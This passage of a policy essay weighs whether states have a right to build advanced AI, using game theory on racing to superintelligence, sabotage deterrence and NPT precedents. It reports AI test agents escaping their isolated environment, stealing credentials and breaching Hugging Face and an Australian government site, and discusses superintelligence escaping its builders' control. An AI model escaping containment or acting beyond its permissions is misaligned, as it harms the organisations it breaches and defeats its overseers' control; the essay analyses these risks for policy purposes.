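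An agreement can also be unfair even if it is freely made, and governments may refuse it for that reason. In *MAD problem*, Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. According to the same article, China's 19th-century "unequal treaties" have also left its officials wary of deals that could lock the country into second place. The threat of exclusion may therefore work best on states too weak to endanger anyone and worst on China, whose restraint other governments want most.

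### Paying states not to build

If members pay states for restraint, a state may threaten to build something merely to get paid. A country that values free development at only 6 and membership at 7 would join without payment. But if it spends 1 on an impressive data centre and persuades the members that it values free development at 10, they would pay it 3, and it would end up with 9 instead of 7. Other countries would then have a reason to do the same.

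The members could prevent this by giving the same benefits to everyone who accepts the limits, so that no country gains extra by making threats. This would also be fairer to countries that never threatened anybody, but it would cost more. If 50 states might join and only five need a payment of 3, paying those five costs 15 and paying all 50 costs 150. Sharing a model's software would be much cheaper than sharing money or chips, because each additional user costs the supplier relatively little.

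Members can also pay too little. In 2007 Ecuador offered not to drill a large oil field beneath the Yasuní rainforest if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, half of what it expected to earn from the oil. Critics called this blackmail. Ecuador replied that it had a right to its oil and was asking others to share the cost of protecting the climate for everyone. By August 2013 donors had paid in only about $13 million, and the president abandoned the plan and opened the field to drilling. Ecuador's right to the oil was fairly clear, so recognising a right is not enough to make other states pay for restraint.

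Governments can also make the exchange without recognising any right. By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases on the continent and set up inspections, but stated that nothing in it recognised or renounced any claim. An AI treaty could likewise provide benefits in return for restraint and leave open whether its members had been entitled to build advanced AI. A state that later withdrew could then not cite the benefits as proof of its right. A government that wants recognition for its own sake might object to the omission, but one that mainly wants chips could accept it.

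### Whether the benefits would last

States often have to accept limits before they receive the benefits, and a state that gives up its AI programme may also lose its bargaining power. Suppose the state in the worked example joins for an annual benefit of 3. After some years its engineers have moved abroad and its equipment is out of date, so developing AI alone is now worth 6 to it instead of 10. The other members can then stop providing the benefit, and the state will stay anyway, because membership alone is still worth 7. If it foresees this, it will ask for more at the start or quietly keep its programme running.

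The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave governments a reason to worry. It lasted 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Mint's *AI in the grip of state control* reports that Washington's restrictions covered even foreign researchers inside American laboratories. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) reports that Washington was worried about cybersecurity at home, used export controls because they were the most powerful tool it had at short notice, and did not seriously consider the effect on its allies.

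The cut-off shows that a country can lose access without having done anything wrong. It doesn't prove that the United States would break a treaty promise to provide access, since there was none covering these models. Leicht concludes that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI under such an administration, though he still considers secure access deals and mutual dependence the best hope for most countries. The alternative is to build a frontier system at home, which he thinks middle powers are not set up to do.

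A recipient is safer with benefits that the supplier can't switch off. Chips in its own data centres are safer than access to a model in California, and a factory that makes chips is safer still. But the supplier worries that the harder a benefit is to switch off, the more it would help a recipient that broke the agreement. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of the draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It*, would presume approval for sales of AI chips within member states but not for sales of the machines that make them. Chips last only a few years, whereas a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave with it.

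Members could reduce both risks by delivering chips in yearly instalments, each after a year of verified restraint. Suppose the arrangement is worth 1 a year to the state, and it values each year's benefit 10 per cent less than the previous year's. The future benefits are then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. The state will keep the agreement as long as it could gain less than 9 by cheating. The supplier, likewise, must value the state's continued restraint more than what it would save by stopping deliveries.

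But instalments work only if both sides expect to keep needing each other. If a government thought that one secret training run would give it a lasting advantage over every rival, the prospect of losing next year's chips would not deter it.

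## Whether building advanced AI makes a state safer

The self-defence argument for a right to build advanced AI relies on the assumption that doing so would make a state safer. A government that expects one secret training run to give it a lasting advantage makes the same assumption. Whether it is true depends on how rivals would react and how much danger the system would pose to the state that built it.

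### A game with two states

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to build a superintelligence, and neither can see what the other is doing. The table gives a score for how secure each state would be, with the first state's score listed first.

| | Second state refrains | Second state builds |
|---|---|---|
| First state refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First state builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The first state does better by building whether or not the second builds. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the second doesn't build, and 2 instead of 1 if it does. The same is true for the second state, so both build and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A government in this position can truthfully say that building makes it safer, but it would still gain from an agreement that stopped both sides from building.

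These scores leave out the danger that a system escapes its builder's control. An escaped system would threaten both states, whichever state built it, so suppose that each project lowers both states' scores by a further L.

| | Second state refrains | Second state builds |
|---|---|---|
| First state refrains | 3, 3 | 1 − L, 4 − L |
| First state builds | 4 − L, 1 − L | 2 − 2L, 2 − 2L |

If the second state refrains, the first gets 4 − L by building and 3 by refraining. If the second state builds, the first gets 2 − 2L by building and 1 − L by refraining. Building therefore changes the first state's payoff by 1 − L in both cases. When L is below 1, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. When L is above 1, each state does better by refraining even if its rival builds, so it has reason to refrain without a treaty.

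If each state would lose 100 points from a loss of control, an L of 1 corresponds to a 1 per cent chance of disaster from each project. A government should build if it puts that chance at half a per cent but not if it puts it at 2 per cent, even if nothing else in its assessment changes. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is for AI as a whole, but a single project with a tenth of that risk would be at or above the 1 per cent threshold. The points are invented, and nobody can measure such a risk to within a percentage point.

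Governments that disagree about L can also harm each other. Suppose L is really 2, but one government believes it is 0.5 and builds. That government gets a payoff of 2 instead of 3, and its more careful rival gets −1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns of this "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious party decides the outcome for everyone.

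### Why a race might defeat itself

One argument against racing doesn't require estimating L. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is too dangerous to be worth it, even though the assumptions seem to make a race necessary.

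Their first reason is that the race could lead to war. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it defeats that power's nuclear deterrent. A rival that is about to lose its deterrent has reason to attack the AI project before it succeeds, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres that it hopes will not lead to a nuclear exchange. The builder could avoid this danger if the rival did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the rival would not be racing either. The builder could try to hide the project, but that is difficult when the project needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that the builder would have no time to spare for safety. Good security would stop the rival from keeping up by stealing the builder's research, but that would give the rival more reason to attack.

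The second danger is that the state loses control of its AI. If AI improved gradually, other states would keep pace or intervene in time, and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. People who expect such an advantage must therefore expect very rapid progress, which would leave the builder little time to develop ways to control the system. A system that could defeat the world's armies could also destroy the state that built it if it escaped.

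The third danger is domestic. Whoever controlled such a system could overpower the rest of the country as well as foreign armies, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

This argument is strong against anyone who accepts both assumptions, but many governments want advanced AI for more modest reasons. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Their assumption that governments are well informed is also doubtful. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This makes a preventive war less likely, but may lead policymakers to underestimate the risk of losing control.

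Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to refrain if the other refrains but to build if the other builds. The game above cannot produce this result, because it assumes a second project adds as much danger as the first. Suppose instead that the first project lowers both states' payoffs by 1.5 and a second lowers them by only 0.5 more, since a world already at risk from one superintelligence has less to lose from another. A state then gets 3 by refraining and 2.5 by building if its rival refrains, and −0.5 by refraining and 0 by building if its rival builds.

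Each state should then refrain if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to refrain too. If the harm from the first project is 2 instead of 1.5, a one-in-three chance that the rival will refrain is enough. States therefore need less trust in each other as the danger grows, which supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections can work even if they are far from perfect.

But a second project could add more danger than the first, since two competitors may both cut corners. If the first project added 0.5 to the danger and the second added 1.5, each state would want to build only if the other did not. Each would then have a reason to start early and hope that the other gave way. A government can't tell which of these games it is in without knowing how the danger grows with the number of projects, and nobody has established that.

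### The danger of holding back

The best reply to all this is that a state that refrains can still face a rival that does not. Katzke and Futerman give an example themselves. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. Holding back is then twice as likely as building to lead to the worst outcome, so a government that cares only about its own survival will build.

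The example depends on treating domination by China as no better than human extinction. If a Chinese system would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and domination is only 40 per cent as bad as extinction, then holding back is as bad as a 9.2 per cent chance of extinction, which is slightly better than building. (The 9.2 per cent is 20 per cent of 46 per cent, and the 46 per cent is 10 per cent plus 40 per cent of the remaining 90 per cent.) Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, went much further. When scientists worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

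If inspections under an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent, the United States would be safer holding back, even if it considered domination as bad as extinction.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build superintelligence because it is dangerous. He thought a comfortable lead would let the country slow down at the critical moment to work on safety, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that the American government would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that under Trump. For the plan to work, the American government must fear China enough to race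 but still be willing to let it catch up a little.

A state that holds back may also be less vulnerable than the game's scores imply. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts think spies would soon erase any lead. If they are right, a score of 1 for refraining while a rival builds is too low. A true score above 2 would make refraining the better response to a rival's project even if L were zero.

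Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They blame American officials and companies for promoting the idea of a race, and worry that this could provoke China into a real one. They also note that Washington has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it were fully committed to racing. China could still have a secret programme, but its public behaviour weakens the argument for building superintelligence on the grounds that China has already started.

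Most countries could not build a superintelligence, so they can't get the game's score of 4, but they still bear the danger from everyone else's projects. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express. An Australian frontier model would not have stopped OpenAI from running the agent. At most, it might have helped Australia detect and block the agent, and Australia could have used a foreign model for that.

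### Building and access in two incidents of 2026

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made a much-quoted case for defensive AI at the same Security Council meeting where Kratsios rejected global control of AI. According to The Indian Express, he said of the attack by OpenAI's agents, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI." He added that his company had relied on a Chinese model because it was less restricted than comparable American ones.

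Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a narrower role for the Chinese model: it helped the company investigate the attack, but there is no evidence that it repelled it. The agents entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. An AI-assisted monitoring system detected the intrusion, and the company's staff closed the entry points and rebuilt the affected machines. The staff also had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

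Hugging Face, which had not built GLM-5.2, advised defenders to have a capable model that they can run on their own infrastructure, tested and ready before an attack. It did not advise them to build one. It added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. OpenAI soon gave Hugging Face access to OpenAI's models through a programme for trusted users, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. The incident is therefore good evidence that defenders need secure access to strong models, but it does little to show that they need to train their own.

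However, a country that relies on open models such as GLM-5.2 depends on the companies that build them, and those companies may stop releasing them. ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026) reports that the American government was considering new restrictions on Chinese models. A model that a country has already downloaded will eventually fall behind newer ones, and attackers can download open models too. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage.

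The incident is also evidence about L. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* recounts that some of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test escaped their isolated environment. OpenAI's own advanced models did not prevent the escape, though the damage was far from catastrophic.

The American export controls of June 2026 are a better argument for building advanced AI. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the directive covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

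Foreign customers had little reason to expect the directive. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. But the directive applied equally to users in allied countries.

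American organisations regained access first, which should worry those countries. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic said that the government had approved the model for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick did not withdraw the remaining controls until 30 June, and Bove (2026) reports that Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide. Four days is a short wait in peacetime, but during a serious cyberattack it could matter a great deal that the developer's home government decides who gets a model back first.

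That is a good reason not to depend on one foreign supplier, but training a frontier model is only one remedy. A government could sign contracts with suppliers in several countries, keep open models ready on its own servers, or join a project with allies. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger, said that other public models could find the flaws that had alarmed the government. A government would need its own frontier model only if all its suppliers might cut it off at the same time and the models it already had were not good enough. Even then, if it trained that model on American processors, it would still depend on the United States for the processors to train the next one.

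### Whether rivals may use force to stop a builder

A state that justifies building a superintelligence as self-defence could make itself less safe, because a rival may say that self-defence also justifies attacking the project. The rival has a stronger reason to strike before the system is ready if the government building it says it will be decisive.

International law leaves very little room for such an attack. The classic test comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. British forces crossed the border in 1837 and set the ship on fire. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the force used must not be unreasonable or excessive.

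Lawyers still disagree about whether Article 51, which permits self-defence if an armed attack "occurs", allows a state to strike first. Some say that a state must wait until an attack has begun. Others accept anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack. A panel of experts that advised the UN Secretary-General took the second view in 2004, but said that a state facing a more distant danger must take its evidence to the Security Council. The United States had claimed a broader right in its 2002 security strategy, arguing that the idea of an imminent threat had to be adapted to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction.

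A training run in another country is not an attack, or even an imminent attack in the ordinary sense. The best argument for treating it as imminent is that there may be no later chance to act. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published principles on attacks by non-state groups, in which he wrote that imminence depends partly on how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be another opportunity to prevent it. If superintelligence would make its owner unbeatable, the last opportunity would come before the system was finished. But a government would still need evidence that the builder planned an attack, not just that it could carry one out.

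Self-defence fits even less well when the fear is that the builder will lose control of its AI, because then no state intends to attack anyone. A government might instead plead necessity, which can excuse a breach of international law if the breach is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. But under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, necessity cannot excuse aggression.

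### Israel's strike on Iraq and the strikes on Iran

The closest precedent is Israel's attack on Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. Israel said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons and that bombing it later would have spread radioactive material over the city. Iraq was a party to the NPT and had accepted safeguards on the reactor, while Israel had never joined the treaty.

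On 19 June the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The same resolution recognised the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states to set up programmes of technological and nuclear development for peaceful purposes.

Defenders of a right to develop AI could point to the word "technological", which covers more than nuclear energy. But the Council limited the right to peaceful programmes consistent with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and it relied on Iraq's acceptance of inspections. No international body inspects AI projects, so a government that says its project is peaceful cannot offer the same evidence. The Council also did not say that states have a right to run a peaceful programme that endangers everyone.

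Governments were more divided over the attacks on Iran in June 2025. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities, military commanders and scientists on 13 June, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Many governments and lawyers called the strikes illegal because no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent. The leaders of the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and the Council, where the United States has a veto, passed no resolution condemning the strikes.

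The strikes on Iran are a weak precedent for bombing a data centre. Some of Israel's defenders argued that the two countries were already at war, having fired missiles at each other in 2024, so Israel did not need to show that a new attack was imminent. The United States and China are not at war. Iran also had a long record of threats against Israel and a stock of highly enriched uranium that inspectors had measured. A government that wanted to attack an AI project would probably have much less evidence of what the system could do or what its owner intended.

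Force may not stop a state's programme. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011) that Iraq began a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme after the 1981 strike on its Osirak reactor. After the 2025 strikes on its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could not verify what had become of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Destroying a data centre might likewise delay an AI project without destroying the knowledge or the copies of the model's weights that its builders need to continue.

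### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang nevertheless think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project, with covert cyberattacks if possible and physical attacks on data centres if necessary. Since every government would expect this, none would try. They think the great powers are already in this position.

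In the game, sabotage lowers the value of being the only builder. We can ignore L for now and assume that a state whose project is sabotaged gets 2, because it has wasted its money and gained nothing. Building alone is then worth more than 3 only if sabotage succeeds less than half the time. If both governments believe that sabotage would usually work, neither has a reason to start.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that sabotage would be this reliable. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a large project, and they find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they think one of them might take the risk if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. This is a problem for deterrence, because the threat would be least believable early on, when an attack could do the most good, and most believable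 in the middle of a crisis.

Nuclear deterrence also has a clearer trigger. A government knows when a missile has hit one of its cities, but it may not know whether a large training run is a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial project. Inspectors and an agreed limit on training would help, but governments that could agree on those might not need the threat of sabotage.

The threat also would not make sabotage lawful. Most governments hold that a cyberattack that wrecks a data centre violates the owner's sovereignty, and bombing one is a use of force whether or not its owner had a right to build AI. Sabotage would also harm bystanders, as attacks on data centres in the Gulf did when they interrupted banking and transport. And a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its project, as Iraq hid its nuclear programme after 1981, which would make it harder for inspectors to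 reassure others that the project is harmless.

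## What recognised rights did in the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties

Inspectors can reassure the rivals of a state developing AI only if that state lets them in, and governments may refuse inspections unless the same agreement recognises their right to develop AI. There is precedent in the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which all combine a ban on weapons with a promise about peaceful uses. The nuclear promise has caused by far the most argument.

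### The wording of Article IV

In the first paragraph of Article IV of the NPT, the parties agree that nothing in the treaty affects their "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from giving anyone nuclear weapons or helping other states to get them, and Article II bars the other parties from making or acquiring them.

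In Article IV(1) of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parties recorded that giving up nuclear weapons did not mean giving up reactors. This confirmed an existing right rather than creating a new one. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) traces that right to the broader freedom of sovereign states to use resources in their own interests. In Hohfeld's terms, Article IV(1) confirms a liberty.

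A state that builds a bomb breaks Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and loses the protection of Article IV, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. Goodman, who spent 30 years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, says that a state with a secret programme loses it too, because Article III requires safeguards. But Article IV mentions only Articles I and II, so a government that has evaded inspectors can claim that it still has the right unless someone proves it was making weapons.

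The word "inalienable" is also misleading, because a state can bargain away part of the right. The United Arab Emirates did so in 2009, when it gave up uranium enrichment in an agreement that made American nuclear exports possible.

The second paragraph looks more like a claim-right. All parties promise to help with "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and have a right to take part in it. Those able to help must also cooperate in developing peaceful applications, with due consideration for poorer regions. However, the paragraph doesn't specify which supplier owes what to whom, and the negotiators left it vague on purpose. According to Goodman, several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out rights to particular technologies and duties to supply fuel, but the conference did not adopt them. The United States said at the time that the promise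 would not override its export controls or force anyone to sell.

The lawyer Daniel Joyner has argued for a broader duty to share. *The Right to Develop Research, Production and Use of Nuclear Energy*, a chapter in a series on non-proliferation law, rejects his interpretation because neither the treaty's text nor states' later conduct supports it.

### Who asked for the right

The first American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 1965, had no article on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The countries that would have to renounce nuclear weapons asked for one. West Germany and Italy had nuclear industries to protect, and worried that inspectors would learn their companies' trade secrets while American competitors escaped inspection. In December 1967 President Johnson tried to ease these worries by offering to open America's own civilian nuclear plants to international inspection.

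Developing countries had few reactors and wanted help. Mexico, which had just led the negotiation of a treaty keeping nuclear weapons out of Latin America, proposed that technologically advanced states have a duty to help, and a softened version became part of the second paragraph of Article IV. Brazil and India wanted to keep the option of using nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. The superpowers refused, because nobody can distinguish such a device from a bomb, but in Article V they promised to make the benefits of such explosions available to others. The promise turned out to be worthless, and by 1995 the treaty's members had recorded that nobody had demonstrated any benefits.

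Diplomats often call the result a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in return for technology and a promise of disarmament. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain*, a paper on the treaty's current troubles, describes it this way. Historians are less sure. In "Strategies of Inhibition" (2015), Francis Gavin treats the treaty as one of many means, including alliances and threats, by which the United States kept other countries from getting the bomb. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (2015), see it as a joint effort by the two superpowers to stop anyone from joining them. Roland Popp's 2017 study of the negotiations gives the smaller countries more credit, describing a superpower project that became a wider compromise.

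The record supports Popp on Article IV, since countries without the bomb did change the text. That doesn't prove the change persuaded them to join. The American and Soviet chairmen also hinted, at one point vehemently, that countries outside the treaty would do badly in peaceful nuclear energy. Argentina and Brazil could have had everything Article IV offered from 1970, but they considered the treaty discriminatory and joined only in 1995 and 1998, after their military governments had fallen.

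### Whether the right covers enrichment

Most reactors need uranium with a larger share of the isotope uranium-235 than the 0.7 per cent found in nature. Centrifuges raise the share to about 4 per cent for reactor fuel and can raise it to about 90 per cent for a bomb. By the usual measure, reaching 4 per cent takes about three-quarters of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 per cent. A country with a large civilian enrichment plant is therefore close to being able to make a weapon, even if it has kept every promise.

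Iran says Article IV gives it a right to enrich, which American officials have long denied. Wendy Sherman, who led the American negotiators, told the Senate in 2013 that Article IV does not mention enrichment. Yet Goodman notes that the Johnson administration told the Senate in 1968, and also told other governments, that the treaty did not prohibit enrichment under safeguards.

The two American statements are consistent. The NPT leaves states at liberty to enrich for peaceful purposes, and members such as Japan and Brazil do. But it does not oblige anyone to sell them centrifuges or protect states' enrichment programmes from every kind of pressure. Iran claims more than this liberty, arguing that other states must respect its decisions about fuel and that sanctions over enrichment therefore violate its rights.

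Even the liberty has limits. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work, and in 2005 the agency's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. In July 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment, with only Qatar voting against. In December it imposed sanctions in a resolution that also recalled the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The Council evidently thought it could recognise the right in general and still order one country to stop exercising part of it. Iran replied that the order was illegal and went on enriching.

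The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided the question of whether it had a right to enrich uranium. The agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent and keep up to 300 kilograms of it, with both limits lasting 15 years. The text referred to Iran's right to nuclear energy "under the relevant articles of the NPT" but did not specify whether those articles cover enrichment, and it added that the deal set no precedent for other states. After an equally ambiguous interim deal in 2013, Iran's leaders announced that the world had recognised their right to enrich, and the American secretary of state, John Kerry, said that it had not.

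The ambiguity let both governments sign, and it did not cause the agreement's collapse. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 because he thought the limits were too weak and expired too soon. Iran then exceeded them, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

### Iran's position under the treaty in late 2026

Iran is still a party to the NPT, and its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 1 November that it upholds its commitments (Khatiri, 2026, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*). In September, however, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month, but Iran has kept them out of its other facilities since the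 Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. These include an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year and inspectors have never seen, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran justifies the exclusion partly by appealing to its rights. During the 2025 war, its parliament passed a law, with 221 of the 223 members present in favour, that suspended cooperation with the agency until certain conditions were met. One condition is that Iran can enjoy its rights under the treaty, including enrichment on its own soil, the Lebanese broadcaster Al-Manar reports. The law thus makes Iran's cooperation depend on its rights, whereas under the treaty a state's promises about weapons limit its right to peaceful use. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has insisted that a state cannot suspend its safeguards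 agreement under any circumstances, according to the text of his November report published on the Iranian site Tabnak.

Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in October that every party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has "22 rights" and that Iran will demand them for as long as it stays. Article IV contains no such list. Members of parliament have registered at least ten bills to leave the treaty, and one member said that crowds who used to chant that nuclear energy was their right now chant that leaving is their right. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that on 23 November the head of parliament's security committee said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership decided to leave.

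The United States may have softened its position. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear in October whether Washington still demanded that Iran not enrich at all. But in November a single unnamed source said Washington wanted a written guarantee that Iran would not resume enriching, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. If Iran gave that guarantee, it would be agreeing to give up a freedom that most members of the treaty keep.

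### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties hold a conference about every five years to review the treaty. The eleventh ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put forward his last draft because he saw no consensus.

The main obstacle to consensus at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The American representative accused Iran of holding the other members hostage and said that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose,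 according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

The disputed sentence only repeated, for one country, what Article II already requires of nearly every state. Iran was objecting to being singled out. Goodman had predicted before the conference that states could agree on peaceful use only in words quoted from the treaty, and called arguments over the scope of the right "both bitter and pointless".

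Disarmament also divided the conference. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments about their own arsenals from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to this resistance as well as to the Iran war. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference over a Ukrainian power station under Russian occupation. Three failures in a row are a bad sign for the treaty, but they are not good evidence that the right to peaceful use is the source of its problems. Members are still bound by their obligations, and the next conference is due in 2031.

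### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Critics of Article IV say that it spreads the means of making weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's "Spreading Temptation" (2009) supports this view. It examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme later, especially if they also faced a military threat. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help trains scientists and supplies equipment, which makes a bomb look cheaper and easier to build when a government begins to want one.

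About four-fifths of the countries that started nuclear weapons programmes had received civilian nuclear help first. The others, including the United States and the Soviet Union, started before help was available. But most countries that never wanted a bomb also received help, so the four-fifths figure is weak evidence on its own. Fuhrmann's statistical comparison is better evidence because it accounts for wealth, threats and other influences. However, a government already considering weapons has a reason to seek civilian agreements, and it is hard to rule out that this explains some of the link between civilian help and weapons programmes.

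Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own aid in "Talking Peace, Making Weapons" (2014). They separated projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and plutonium extraction, from the agency's other projects in fields such as medicine and farming. Countries that received fuel-cycle assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The finding is awkward for the agency, which also inspects the countries it helps, but it is not a reason to withhold medical aid such as radiotherapy machines.

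Nicholas Miller's "Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation" (2017) is more reassuring. Miller compared countries with and without nuclear power programmes from 1954 to 2000, and found that those with them were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that nuclear power gives a country more technical ability. But it also draws foreign attention, so others are more likely to detect a secret weapons project, and it makes sanctions more damaging, because a country that depends on foreign fuel and reactors has more to lose. He counts Iran among the exceptions to this pattern.

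The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which involved only training or a research reactor, while Miller looked at programmes to generate electricity. A country may learn enough from a research reactor to begin a bomb project without depending on foreign suppliers for its electricity. Together, the findings suggest that the danger depends on which technology a country receives and how much it still needs its suppliers afterwards. A general right to "nuclear energy" covers both the safest and the most dangerous cases.

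### Whether the treaty restrained its members

Most members of the NPT have never tried to build a bomb, but this alone does not show that the treaty stopped them. States that want no nuclear weapons lose little by joining, so they are more willing to join.

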